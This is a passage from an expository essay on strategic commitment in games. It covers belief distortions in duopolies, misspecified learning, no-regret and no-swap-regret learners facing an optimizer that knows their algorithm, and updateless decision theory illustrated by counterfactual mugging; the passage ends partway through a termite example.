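| Cooperate | 10, 10 | 0, 11 | 0, 0 |
| Defect | 11, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Withdraw | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When players have accurate beliefs, mutual defection and mutual withdrawal are Nash equilibria, but mutual cooperation is not, because each player would gain by defecting. Now suppose each player mistakes cooperation for withdrawal but recognises the other two actions. If the opponent cooperates, defects and withdraws with probabilities c, d and w, the player believes these probabilities are 0, d and c + w.

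When one player is going to cooperate, the other believes that the first will withdraw, and so expects to get 0 whatever it does. Cooperating is then as good as any other choice, so the second player can cooperate. The same is true with the roles reversed, so both can cooperate and get 10 each.

If one player becomes clear-sighted, it sees that the other will cooperate, so it prefers to defect and get 11. But the other player recognises defection, and its only best response is to defect too, which leaves the clear-sighted player with 1. (The two could also settle on mutual withdrawal, which would give it 0.) No other distortion would give a player more than 10 either, because that requires defecting with some probability, and any chance of defection makes its opponent defect.

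The example depends on cooperating and defecting giving the same payoff against an opponent that withdraws. If defecting gave even a slightly higher payoff, both players would defect. The distortion is also not monotone, because the more a player cooperates, the more it seems to its opponent to be withdrawing. The example therefore meets the strong version's condition on deviations but not its condition on beliefs. Each player expects 0 but gets 10, so a player that learned from its payoffs would discover after one round that its opponent had not withdrawn.

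### Distortions that survive evidence

A distortion function turns an opponent's actual strategy into a belief about that strategy. It uses no prior and no stream of evidence, so it is not an updating rule. Heller and Winter leave to future work sequential games and games with private information, where a distortion could violate conditionalization. An updating rule can still be valued the way they value a distortion, by how others respond to it as well as by how accurate it is. Heller and Winter's results do not settle whether a useful distortion can last in an agent that keeps learning.

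*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020, revised September 2025) studies agents who conditionalize correctly but may have ruled out the truth from the start. In its version of the duopoly, the price is β - r × (total quantity), plus random noise. Firms hold a fixed belief about the slope r and learn β from the prices they see.

Suppose that β and r are both 1, but one firm is certain that r is 1/2. Against an accurate rival, it ends up producing 1/2 while the rival produces 1/4, so the price averages 1/4. The firm infers that β is 0.625, because 0.625 - 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.25. Given these beliefs, producing 1/2 is its best response to the rival's 1/4. The firm predicts the average price exactly, so more data from competing with accurate rivals will not correct its mistake. It earns 1/8, while accurate firms facing each other earn 1/9 each.

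The firm's commitment lies in its prior, not in how it updates. The prior gives the true slope zero probability, and conditionalization can never raise a probability from zero. If the prior had also allowed the true slope, the firm could have learned it and lost its advantage. He and Libgober show that a model can reliably do better than a correct one only if it excludes something the correct model allows.

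Learning can also make a distortion more useful. He and Libgober give an example with two equally likely games, in which accurate players average a payoff of 0.35. The best commitments would average 0.4, but they require a different action in each game. No player with a single fixed belief about the game can average more than 0.325. A player with an "illusion of control" thinks only its own action affects the outcome, but it learns from its results which of two theories about that effect fits best. It makes the right commitment in each game and averages 0.4. When payoffs don't depend on anyone else's action, no mistaken model can do better than the correct one, a result that agrees with Brown's theorem.

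Whether a bias lasts may also depend on how common it is. In another of their examples, two players each invest a little or a lot. In one version, two low investors get 2 each and two high investors get 2.5 each. If one invests a little and the other a lot, the low investor gets 3 and the high investor gets 0.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by investing little whatever the other does, yet both do better if both invest a lot. Some players misunderstand how investment affects productivity and overestimate the return, more so when they mostly see low investment.

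| Match | Payoff when nearly all players are accurate | Payoff when nearly all are mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate player against accurate | 2 | 2 |
| Accurate player against mistaken | 3 | 2 |
| Mistaken player against accurate | 0.5 | 2 |
| Mistaken player against mistaken | 2.5 | 2.5 |

When mistaken players are rare, they invest heavily even against accurate players and do badly. When they are common, they see high investment more often and overestimate the return less. They then invest heavily only with each other and earn 2.5 on average, while a rare accurate player earns 2. Cooperation can survive in this prisoner's dilemma because the players are mistaken about the payoffs, whereas Heller and Winter's players know the payoffs and misjudge only their opponents.

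Other recent work considers learners that do not conditionalize. According to *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025), conservative updating can outperform conditionalization for a lone agent with a wrong model, so departing from conditionalization can help an agent even when it influences no one else. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025) reports simulations in which learners differ in how reliably they move towards actions with higher payoffs. For each learning rule studied, evolution settled in some games on learners that make some errors. This was most common in games with several equilibria, such as the snowdrift game, whose payoffs have the same order as those in Chicken.

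### When others cannot see the rule

A distortion that works by influencing opponents fails if they don't respond to it. He and Libgober point out that if players never know which kind of opponent they face, accurate players in a single fixed game cannot do worse than mistaken ones. Both kinds meet the same mix of opponents, and the accurate ones best-respond to it. In Heller and Winter's evolutionary account, opponents only have to recognise biased players as a separate group and learn how that group behaves; they need not know what those players believe.

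Even slightly unreliable observation may be a problem. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the advantage of moving first disappears when there is any noise in what the second mover sees. Suppose one firm in the duopoly moves first and its rival expects it to make 1/2. If every signal could be an error, the rival attributes any unexpected signal to noise and makes 1/4 whatever it sees. But then the first firm would earn about 0.141 by making 3/8, compared with 0.125 by making 1/2, so the rival's expectation was wrong. The expectation is right only if both firms make 1/3, as they would if they moved at the same time.

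This argument assumes that neither firm randomises. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) shows that Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium with randomisation that stays close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) proves that in almost all games, at least one of the outcomes possible under perfect observation remains approximately possible when there is a little noise. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment that varied the quality of the signal in a game like Bagwell's and found no support for his result among experienced players.

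A cost of observing the first move can undermine commitment as much as noise does. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) showed that in many standard games, if the second mover must incur even a small cost to see the first move, the payoffs are the same as if it could not see the move at all. This is because a player that is already sure what it would see has no reason to incur the cost.

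Heller and Winter's results are less sensitive because they assume a different kind of imperfect observation. An opponent recognises a deviator with probability p and never mistakes an ordinary player for one, so it cannot dismiss an observed deviation as noise. All their results hold if p is close enough to 1, and some hold when p is low. In the withdrawal game, a clear-sighted defector gets 1 if recognised and 11 if not, an average of 11 - 10p. Deviating therefore brings no gain if p is at least 0.1.

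In the duopoly, the deluded firm earns only 1/12 if its rival fails to notice the delusion and keeps making 1/3. The delusion earns more on average than accurate beliefs only if the rival notices it more than two-thirds of the time. A milder bias, which led the firm to make slightly more than 1/3, would raise its average profit if the rival had any chance of noticing. The small excess costs the firm very little when the rival fails to notice, and gains it more when the rival notices and cuts back.

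### Who chooses first?

Even if every rule is visible, the theory often allows many outcomes. In the duopoly, these include equal shares and the Stackelberg outcome with either firm as the leader. Heller and Winter also show that in large classes of games, dropping either monotonicity or the plausibility condition allows almost any outcome that gives each player at least a certain minimum payoff, as long as nobody plays a strictly dominated strategy. An owner who knows the theory still doesn't know whether to choose a deluded manager or an accurate one, and if both owners choose deluded managers, both earn nothing.

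Each owner would therefore like to see the other's choice before making its own. But if its rival is watching, an owner would like to choose the deluded manager first, so that the rival responds with an accurate one. The rival could try to prevent this by announcing that it will choose a deluded manager whatever the other owner does. That announcement is a rule for choosing rules, which the owners would have to choose even earlier. Making a rule conditional on the other player's rule therefore only moves the problem to an earlier stage.

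The models stop this regress by assumption. In Heller and Winter's version with principals, both principals choose at once, so neither can respond to the other. In the evolutionary models, the population's beliefs change much more slowly than its actions, so players have time to adapt to a bias before it disappears. Real players may not keep their rules fixed that long. *Evolving Rules* (2025), a paper on how firms learn in Cournot markets, cites long experiments in which people seem to change their learning rules as they go.

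Letting players choose when to commit does not necessarily produce a leader and a follower. Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013) analysed a duopoly, based on a model by Hamilton and Slutsky, in which the firms choose when to commit to a quantity. The Stackelberg equilibria disappeared when they assumed that players reason only a few steps ahead, to a degree consistent with other experiments. In some outcomes both firms produced the Cournot quantity, and in others the first mover committed to a quantity between the Cournot and Stackelberg leader levels. When they also allowed for random errors, their model could explain the main features of an earlier experiment on the game.

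## Which learning algorithm is safe to commit to against an opponent who knows it?

In the duopoly, each owner fixed a manager's beliefs once, and the firms then settled into steady play. A player who meets the same opponent many times may instead commit to a learning algorithm, which determines its action in each round from everything that has happened so far. This is an updating rule for repeated play, although strictly it is a policy because it produces actions rather than beliefs.

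Computer scientists study this commitment as a game between a learner and an optimizer. The learner picks an algorithm. The optimizer knows the algorithm and both players' payoffs, and it chooses its moves over T rounds of the same game to maximise its own total payoff. Like the predictor in Chicken, the optimizer knows how the other player will respond, but it also has many rounds to influence what the learner sees.

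### Regret and swap regret

Suppose that in round t the optimizer plays aₜ and the learner plays bₜ, which gives the learner a payoff of u(aₜ, bₜ). The learner's regret after T rounds is

max_b Σₜ [u(aₜ, b) - u(aₜ, bₜ)].

Regret is how much more the learner would have earned by playing the best single action b in every round. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, whatever the optimizer does. In the long run, a no-regret learner therefore earns about as much per round as it would have with the best fixed action.

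Swap regret compares the learner with a wider set of alternatives. Let π be a rule that names a substitute for each of the learner's actions. Swap regret is

max_π Σₜ [u(aₜ, π(bₜ)) - u(aₜ, bₜ)].

If an algorithm is no-swap-regret, in the rounds where it played any given action, no other action would have done noticeably better on average.

*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) uses rock-paper-scissors to show the difference between regret and swap regret. Suppose the learner and the optimizer tie in every round and play each move equally often. The learner averages 0, and any fixed move would also have averaged 0, so it has no regret. But the learner would have won every round if it had swapped each move for the one that beats it, playing paper whenever it had played rock, for example. Its swap regret is therefore 1 per round.

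Both measures hold the optimizer's moves fixed, just as Brown's and Good's theorems hold the evidence fixed. The measures therefore do not account for how the optimizer would have responded to a different learner.

Many popular no-regret algorithms are mean-based, which means they rarely play an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. An algorithm is γ-mean-based if, over T rounds, it plays an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's total is more than γT below another's. These totals include what each action would have earned in rounds when the learner did not play it. The algorithm is mean-based if γ shrinks to zero as T grows.

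The standard example is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge. The learner starts with equal weights on its actions and updates each weight after every round:

new weight of b = old weight of b × exp(η u(aₜ, b)).

The learner then plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. The learning rate η sets how strongly the learner reacts to each round. The update resembles conditionalization, except that the multiplying factor depends on payoffs rather than likelihoods.

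An agent that does conditionalize can behave much the same way. If it is certain that its opponent draws every move from one unknown but unchanging distribution, it will come to play whatever would have done best against the opponent's past moves. It updates correctly, but its prior rules out an opponent who plans ahead.

### Training the learner and then profiting

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proved that the optimizer can always get close to its Stackelberg value, V, per round against a no-regret learner, as long as none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated (roughly, made redundant by its other actions). The optimizer repeats its Stackelberg strategy, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is strictly the learner's best. Any other response then lowers the learner's payoff by a fixed amount, so a no-regret learner can choose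 one in only a vanishing share of rounds. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) accordingly measures an optimizer's performance by its shortfall from V, called Stackelberg regret.

The optimizer cannot average more than its Stackelberg value V in the long run against a no-swap-regret learner. Each action the learner plays must be close to a best response to the optimizer's average play in the rounds where the learner chose that action. The optimizer could have committed to that average play as a Stackelberg strategy, so it can't average more than about V in those rounds. The same limit applies against any no-regret learner if the game is constant-sum or the learner has only two actions. With two actions, having no regret implies having no swap regret.

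With three actions, a mean-based learner can be less protected. The next table gives an example from Deng and colleagues, with the optimizer's payoff first and the learner's second. The 0.1 stands for a small payoff that they let shrink as the number of rounds grows.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | -2, -1 | -2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, -1 | -2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, which gives the optimizer -2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, none of the learner's actions gives the optimizer more than 0 on average. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

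Now suppose there are 1,000 rounds, and the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far. The optimizer plays Top for the first 500 rounds and Bottom for the rest:

| Rounds | Optimizer | Learner | Totals for Left, Mid, Right at the end | Optimizer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-500 | Top | Left | 50, -500, 0 | 0 |
| 501-550 | Bottom | Left | 0, -450, 0 | 0 |
| 551-1,000 | Bottom | Right | -450, 0, 0 | 900 |

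In the first 500 rounds, the optimizer earns nothing but drives Mid's total far down. After it switches to Bottom, Left loses its small lead within 50 rounds and the learner moves to Right. Mid is now the best response, but its total takes another 450 rounds to recover, and the game ends at that point. The optimizer earns 2 in each of those 450 rounds.

Multiplicative weights shifts between actions gradually, which reduces the optimizer's payoff, but with η = 0.1 the same plan still earns it about 730. As the small payoff shrinks and the game lengthens, the optimizer's average payoff per round against any mean-based learner approaches 1.

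The learner in the table earns 0 in total. Always playing Mid or always playing Right would also have earned 0, so the learner has no regret. Its swap regret is 450, because it would have earned 1 instead of 0 by playing Mid in every round where it played Right. A no-swap-regret learner could not have kept playing Right for so long.

In this game, the learner loses little when the optimizer gains. If the optimizer had played an even mix of Top and Bottom throughout and the learner had responded with Right, the learner would also have averaged 0. In other settings, the optimizer's gain reduces the learner's payoff. *Mean-based algorithms* (Durmann and Kleber, 2026) describes an auction scheme from Braverman and colleagues (2018), who introduced the mean-based property. The seller starts with low prices, so that bidding high builds up a good record, and then raises them while the buyer's algorithm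 keeps bidding high. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues note that the seller can take the buyer's entire surplus this way, but they also cite contract problems in which both sides gain when the learner uses an algorithm that can be manipulated.

### Describing an algorithm by the outcomes it allows

Algorithms are difficult to compare directly because each one specifies how to play after every possible history. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues replace each algorithm with a simpler object, its menu. An optimizer playing against the algorithm can influence how often each pair of actions occurs, and the menu is the set of all such frequencies it can bring about in the long run, together with all averages of them. Over a long game, these frequencies alone determine both players' average payoffs. By committing to an algorithm, the learner in effect offers its menu to the optimizer, which picks the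 outcome it likes best.

They prove that a closed, convex set of outcomes is the menu of some algorithm if and only if, for every mixed strategy the optimizer might repeat forever, the set contains an outcome in which the learner answers it with some mixed strategy of its own. A learner can therefore always add outcomes to a menu. The two players agree on a schedule of moves that leads to the added outcome, and the learner returns to its original algorithm if the optimizer departs from the schedule.

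If the learner has no weakly dominated actions, all no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu. It consists of the outcomes in which the learner best-responds to a fixed strategy, and averages of these. An optimizer therefore gains nothing from knowing which no-swap-regret algorithm it faces. Every no-regret algorithm's menu contains these outcomes and may contain others. For example, the menu of multiplicative weights also includes outcomes that an optimizer reaches by training the learner.

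### Which algorithms are Pareto-optimal?

A learner often does not know what its opponent wants. One algorithm Pareto-dominates another if it gives the learner at least as high a long-run average payoff against every possible optimizer and a higher one against at least one. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm Pareto-dominates it.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that every no-swap-regret algorithm is Pareto-optimal. Multiplicative weights is not, in some games. Nor is any other member of follow-the-regularized-leader, a family of algorithms that maximise past payoff minus a penalty for extreme strategies. Their example uses payoffs from a contract problem, in which the optimizer chooses N or Y and the learner gets:

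| | N | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | -1/6 | 1/3 |
| C | -1/2 | 1/2 |

Suppose the game lasts 1,200 rounds. For the first 600, the optimizer plays N a third of the time and Y two-thirds of the time. B and C would each earn about 100 in these rounds, and the learner plays C. The optimizer then plays N for the other 600 rounds. C's total drops quickly, but B's takes all 600 rounds to fall from 100 to 0, so the learner switches to B, stays with it, and loses all it had gained. It ends with 0, the same as if it had always played A. It has no regret, but playing A whenever it played B would have earned it 100 more, or 1/12 per round.

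Every outcome in a no-regret menu gives the learner at least 0 in this game, because the learner can always secure 0 by playing A. Suppose a new algorithm's menu leaves out an outcome that gives the learner exactly 0 and has swap regret. Optimizers that would have chosen that outcome must choose another, which cannot be worse for the learner and in some cases is strictly better. Optimizers that preferred other outcomes choose as before, so the new algorithm dominates the old one.

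This argument leads to a general test for no-regret menus with finitely many corners. Such a menu is Pareto-optimal exactly when its worst outcomes for the learner are the same as those in the no-swap-regret menu. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues conjecture that the test also works for no-regret menus with curved edges.

Infinitely many learning algorithms are Pareto-optimal, including some that never learn. If the learner has a unique favourite outcome, always playing its action from that outcome is Pareto-optimal, however much regret this causes. For example, if Alice's unique favourite outcome in repeated Chicken is to dare while the other driver swerves, daring in every round is Pareto-optimal for her.

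### Choosing an algorithm for an uncertain opponent

A learner with some idea of its opponent's aims can narrow the choice. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025), in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, assume that the optimizer has one of k possible payoff functions, or types, and that the learner knows the probability of each type. They show how to find the no-regret algorithm that gives the learner the highest expected payoff. The method assigns an outcome to each type, and chooses these outcomes to maximise the learner's average payoff, weighted by the types' probabilities, under three constraints:

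- The learner has no regret in any of the outcomes.
- Each type likes its own outcome at least as much as any other type's.
- Each type gets at least its Stackelberg value, which it could always get by other means.

All three constraints are linear in the frequencies of action pairs, so this is a linear program, which a computer can solve in time polynomial in the size of the game and the number of types. To carry out the solution, the learner lets the optimizer pick one of the assigned outcomes and then follows a schedule that leads to it. If the optimizer departs from the schedule, the learner switches to a no-swap-regret algorithm for the rest of the game.

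The next game shows why using a no-swap-regret algorithm from the start can be worse for the learner. The learner's payoff comes first.

| | R | S |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| B | 7.1, 0 | 2.1, 1 |
| C | 7, 3 | 1, 0 |

Both players would do well if the learner played C and the optimizer played R. But B always gives the learner slightly more than C, so a no-swap-regret learner stops playing C. The optimizer then has nothing to gain from R, so it plays S and the learner responds with A, which gives the learner 3 and the optimizer 1.

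Suppose the learner instead offers a schedule that alternates between C with R and A with S. The learner averages 5 and the optimizer averages 2, so both prefer it. The learner has no regret, because always playing B against the same moves would have averaged only 4.6. It does have some swap regret, because B would have earned 0.1 more each time it played C. The schedule could use C and R in up to 90 per cent of rounds without giving the learner regret. At 90 per cent, the learner would average 6.6 and the optimizer 2.8.

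Here the learner profits by committing to forgo a small gain that the optimizer would otherwise expect it to take. The no-regret requirement limits how much the learner can gain this way. In repeated Chicken, the other driver does best when he dares and Alice swerves, and he can get that outcome nearly every round against any no-regret algorithm by always daring. The third constraint therefore leaves Alice with -1 per round whichever no-regret algorithm she picks. By using one, she avoids crashing every round into a driver who dares regardless, but she gives up the advantage of always daring.

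Without the no-regret requirement, the best commitment is harder to find. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give a method that is efficient if either the game or the number of types is small. They also prove that deciding whether any algorithm would hold each type to a given payoff is NP-hard, so an efficient general test is unlikely.

A learner that wants to maximise its payoff against the worst type can get around this difficulty. It starts with an optimistic target and tries to keep average play within a set of outcomes that would achieve it. If the optimizer's moves make this impossible, the learner lowers the target slightly and tries again. The optimizer must therefore either do part of the computation, by showing that each target is out of reach, or accept an outcome that may be worse for it.

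### Is exploitation hard to compute?

An opponent might be unable to work out how to exploit a learner. Deng and colleagues described the optimizer's task against a mean-based learner as steering. The running totals for the learner's actions largely determine what it will do next, and each of the optimizer's moves changes those totals. They left open how to compute the optimizer's best sequence of moves.

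Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) show in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that no efficient method can do this well in every game, unless P = NP. Against any fixed mean-based algorithm whose γ shrinks fast enough, every efficient method falls short of the best sequence of moves in some games by at least a fixed amount per round, even if the method may randomise its moves in each round and the benchmark may not. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman earlier proved a similar result for multiplicative weights, without randomisation.

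This result offers a learner little protection, because it concerns the best possible exploitation in specially constructed games, where the number of actions can grow with the number of rounds. In the game with Top and Bottom, the optimizer needed to switch only once to earn far more than its Stackelberg value. A no-swap-regret algorithm protects the learner however much the optimizer can compute, because no sequence of moves can earn the optimizer much more than that value.

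The optimizer can also do reasonably well without knowing the algorithm precisely. In *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026), the optimizer receives advice about the learner's algorithm and uses it to approximate the Stackelberg response. That response is optimal against no-swap-regret learners but may not be optimal against learners that only avoid ordinary regret.

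### Where the guarantees stop

All these results assume that the players repeat one game with fixed payoffs. If the payoffs changed partway through, an action's past results would be little help in choosing what to play next. The work on menus also assumes that the learner knows its own payoffs from the start and sees the optimizer's full mixed strategy after each round. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues extend some of their results to learners that must discover their payoffs, but leave open how best to define a menu for games with private information or several moves per round.

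A learner that sees only the payoff of the action it took also learns more slowly. Durmann and Kleber prove that, in this case, the threshold γ of a mean-based algorithm cannot shrink faster than in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds so far.

The guarantees also concern long-run averages. With a suitable learning rate η, the regret of multiplicative weights grows roughly as √T, so the learner needs four times as many rounds to halve its regret per round. In the meantime, an optimizer may beat the Stackelberg value even in a zero-sum game, where it cannot do so in the long run. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis distinguish two sources of such gains. The time the learner takes to abandon bad actions gives the optimizer a total gain on the order of 1/η, and the learner's delay in responding to changes in play gives it a gain on the order of ηT. A higher learning rate therefore reduces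 the first but increases the second. Optimizers in these models also value every round equally. One that cared less about later rounds would have less reason to spend half the game training the learner.

The learner must also be unable to abandon its algorithm midway. In the game with Top and Bottom, a learner free to do so would switch to Mid as soon as it noticed the optimizer's plan, and an optimizer that expected this would not train it in the first place. But the same freedom would hurt the learner in the game where it averaged 5. It could gain 0.1 by playing B whenever the schedule called for C, and an optimizer that expected this would refuse to play R. Any changes of mind the learner plans in advance are part of the algorithm, and the optimizer can take them into account.

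Finally, the optimizer may itself be a learner. Durmann and Kleber report, from earlier work by Durmann and colleagues, that if all players use mean-based algorithms, their play converges to rationalizable actions, which are those that players who reason about one another's rationality could choose. In many models of price competition, the only rationalizable outcomes are at or near a Nash equilibrium. In the duopoly from the previous section, two such learners would end up producing about as much as two firms with accurate beliefs.

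But if players can choose their algorithms, this outcome is as unstable as accurate beliefs were. A firm whose rival uses a no-regret algorithm can stop learning and produce the deluded firm's quantity in every round. The rival will learn to cut back, so the choice of whether to learn is another game of Chicken.

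## When is it better to commit to not updating at all?

A firm that stops learning and always produces the same quantity ignores everything its rival does. An updateless agent can still respond differently to different observations, but it chooses every response using the probabilities it held before it observed anything.

AI researchers often explain the idea with a thought experiment from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), which *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) retells with smaller sums. Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. The agent knows all this when the coin lands heads and Omega asks for the money.

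| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | -$10 | $100 | $45 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the coin toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (-10) + ½ × 100 = 45 dollars more than refusing. Once the coin has landed heads, paying costs $10 and brings nothing. This conflict can arise even if Omega is an imperfect predictor. If Omega predicts payers and refusers correctly with the same probability r, paying is better before the toss whenever r is above 0.55.

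Alice in Chicken never had to carry out the harmful part of her plan, but an agent committed to paying Omega has to pay half the time, knowing whenever it pays that it will not get the prize. Brown's argument for conditionalizing assumes that the agent's payoff after one piece of evidence does not depend on what it would have done after another. The argument fails here because the payoff after tails depends on what the agent would have done after heads.

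### Choosing each action by the prior

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. He treats the agent as a program, S, that takes its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. The world is a larger program that runs S at certain points. The agent works out how the world program would run if S returned each possible output on that input, then picks the output with the best results.

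In the mugging, the tails branch of the world program contains Omega's prediction of what S would return on the input "heads", although it never runs S on that input. If the prediction is accurate, changing S's output changes the prediction and therefore the prize, which Dai counts as a consequence of the choice. The agent never sets the probability of tails to zero, so it still includes the $100 prize in its calculation.

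Demski and colleagues write this version, now called UDT 1.0, as

π\*(o) = argmaxₐ Eₚ(u | π\*(o) = a).

Here o is the observation, a is one of the actions available after it, u is utility, and Eₚ is the expected value under the prior p. The condition π\*(o) = a means "my response to o is a", not that o has happened. An agent that conditionalized would also condition on o, dropping every branch where o does not occur. In the mugging, UDT 1.0 assigns an expected utility of 45 to paying after heads and 0 to refusing, so the agent pays.

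The agent also needs beliefs about what follows from its own output, and these depend on mathematics as well as on facts about the world. Dai assumed that a "mathematical intuition" subroutine supplies these beliefs, but left open how it would work. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister (2011) restates the subroutine as a function that takes an input and an output and gives a probability for each way the world might run.

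### Choosing the whole policy at once

UDT 1.0 can fail when the agent has to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is its second turn, and asks again. The agent knows throughout that it gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

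Under UDT 1.0, the agent chooses its response to each turn separately. If it gives probability q to pressing green on the other turn, then pressing green is worth 10q and pressing red is worth 5(1 - q), so it presses red when q is below one third. An agent can therefore correctly expect to press red on the other turn, press red both times, and get $5 instead of $10. If it could not tell the turns apart, it would press green, because one response would then determine both presses.

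Dai corrected this in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* (2010). He explained that he had assumed the best overall strategy would emerge from choosing the best output for each input, until he found an apparent counterexample. The new version, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy:

π\* = argmax_π Eₚ(u | π\* = π).

With two turns and two buttons, there are four policies. Pressing green on both turns is worth $10, pressing red on both is worth $5, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing, so the agent presses green twice. McAllister notes that this calculation does not depend on any input. An agent that remembers the best policy can look up its response to whatever it observes.

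*UDT1.01*, a later post, describes the difference between UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 in terms of game theory. An agent's selves in different situations are like players with the same payoffs. Pressing red twice is a Nash equilibrium because neither self would gain by switching alone. UDT 1.0 can get stuck in that equilibrium, while UDT 1.1 picks the best combination of choices.

Choosing a whole policy is hard because there can be so many to compare. Suppose an agent plays for ten rounds, with two possible observations and two possible actions in each. *UDT1.01* indexes the agent's choices by the strings of fewer than ten observations. There are 1,023 such strings and two possible actions for each, which gives about 10³⁰⁸ policies. No shortcut works in every case, because an environment could reward one exact policy and punish all the others.

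### Should the agent pay Omega?

The case for paying rests on the view that the agent chooses for both branches. According to *Another attempt to explain UDT*, the decision affects a heads universe and a tails universe of equal weight, so agreeing to pay gains more overall. Demski and colleagues compare this to a utilitarian maximising total welfare, but across the agent's possible selves instead of across different people. *UDT1.01* adds that an observation tells the agent which possible situation it is in, but gives it no reason to disregard the others.

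A symmetric version of the mugging makes the case stronger, because an agent that pays does better however the coin lands, instead of losing money on one result to gain on the other. Omega asks for $10 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $100 if it would have paid after the opposite result. An agent that always pays ends up with $90, and one that always refuses ends up with nothing. Yet an agent that has updated on the coin's result still sees paying as a loss, because its $100 depends on what it would have done after the other result.

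The case against paying is that the agent knows the coin landed heads, and Nesov stipulates that the agent's choice will change nothing else in reality. Someone who refuses can agree that a binding promise to pay would have been a good bet before the toss, but point out that nobody made one.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a related argument in *On Functional Decision Theory*, about a theory similar to Dai's. He considers a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Taking both boxes guarantees an agent $1,000 more than taking one, but almost everyone who takes one leaves with $1,000,000, while most people who take both leave with $1,000. Schwarz still considers it irrational to take only one, because he does not judge a choice by how well the people who make it tend to do. By the same standard, the $45 advantage shows that it is good to be the kind of agent that pays,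 but not that paying is rational once the coin has landed.

Even a supporter of paying has to say which probabilities count as the prior. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the one-half in the calculation comes from. If the prior probability of heads is p, paying is worth -10p + 100(1 - p), or 100 - 110p. This is positive only if p is below 10/11, so an updateless agent that was already almost certain of heads when it adopted its prior would refuse. Under the theory, an agent should pay only if its prior dates, at least in effect, from before it knew the result.

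### When evidence should still count

An updateless agent can still use what it learns. Demski and colleagues show this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. Omega tosses the coin several times as a demonstration before the toss that counts. Whether the agent should use the demonstration tosses depends on how Omega makes its prediction.

Suppose that after tails, Omega considers what the agent would have done after heads, given the same demonstration flips. The agent should then estimate the probability of heads from the flips, and pay only if that probability is below 10/11. With ten demonstration flips, it should refuse only if all ten land heads, which raises the probability of another head to 11/12. After nine heads and one tail, the probability is 10/12, so it should pay.

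Now suppose Omega gives the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's probability of paying, averaged over all the flips the agent might have seen. Refusing after ten heads then reduces the chance of getting the $100 in every tails branch, including those where the demonstration flips were mixed. The agent should pay no matter which flips it sees, just as it would if the coin were fair.

The next table compares the two cases for an agent that considers refusing after ten heads. A run of ten heads has a probability of 1/11, and a run of eleven has a probability of 1/12, so refusing saves an average of $10/12, or 83 cents.

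| How Omega predicts | Average saving from refusing | Average prize money lost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the flips the agent saw | $0.83 | $0.76 | $0.08 gain |
| By averaging over all possible flips | $0.83 | $4.55 | $3.71 loss |

Demski and colleagues generalise this by dividing the expected utility of a response into branches, one for each observation o in a set of mutually exclusive observations, exactly one of which will occur:

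Eₚ(u | φ) = Σₒ p(o | φ) Eₚ(u | φ, o).

Here φ is the statement that the agent responds to a particular observation, o₁, with a particular action. If this response has a negligible effect on the probability of any branch and on the expected utility of every branch except o₁, the other terms in the sum are constant, and the agent can improve only the term for o₁. It does so by choosing the action with the highest expected utility given o₁, which is what a conditionalizing agent would choose. Demski and colleagues credit Dai with a similar point in *Why (and why not) Bayesian Updating?* (2009).

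One of Dai's examples meets these conditions. An agent predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn that starts with five red balls and five white, and it earns a score for accuracy. Its prediction after one sequence of draws affects neither the later draws nor its score after any other sequence. The best policy is to give red a probability equal to the share of red balls left, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. An agent following this policy never updates its prior, but it makes the same predictions as an agent that does.

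In the mugging, the agent's response to heads changes the value of the tails branch. A response can also change how likely the branches are, as Alice's does in Chicken. *UDT1.01* gives another example, in which a house has a 1 per cent chance of a termite infestation that would cost $10,000. Omega sends the owner a letter if either the house has termites or the owner will respond to the letter by sending $100, but not both.

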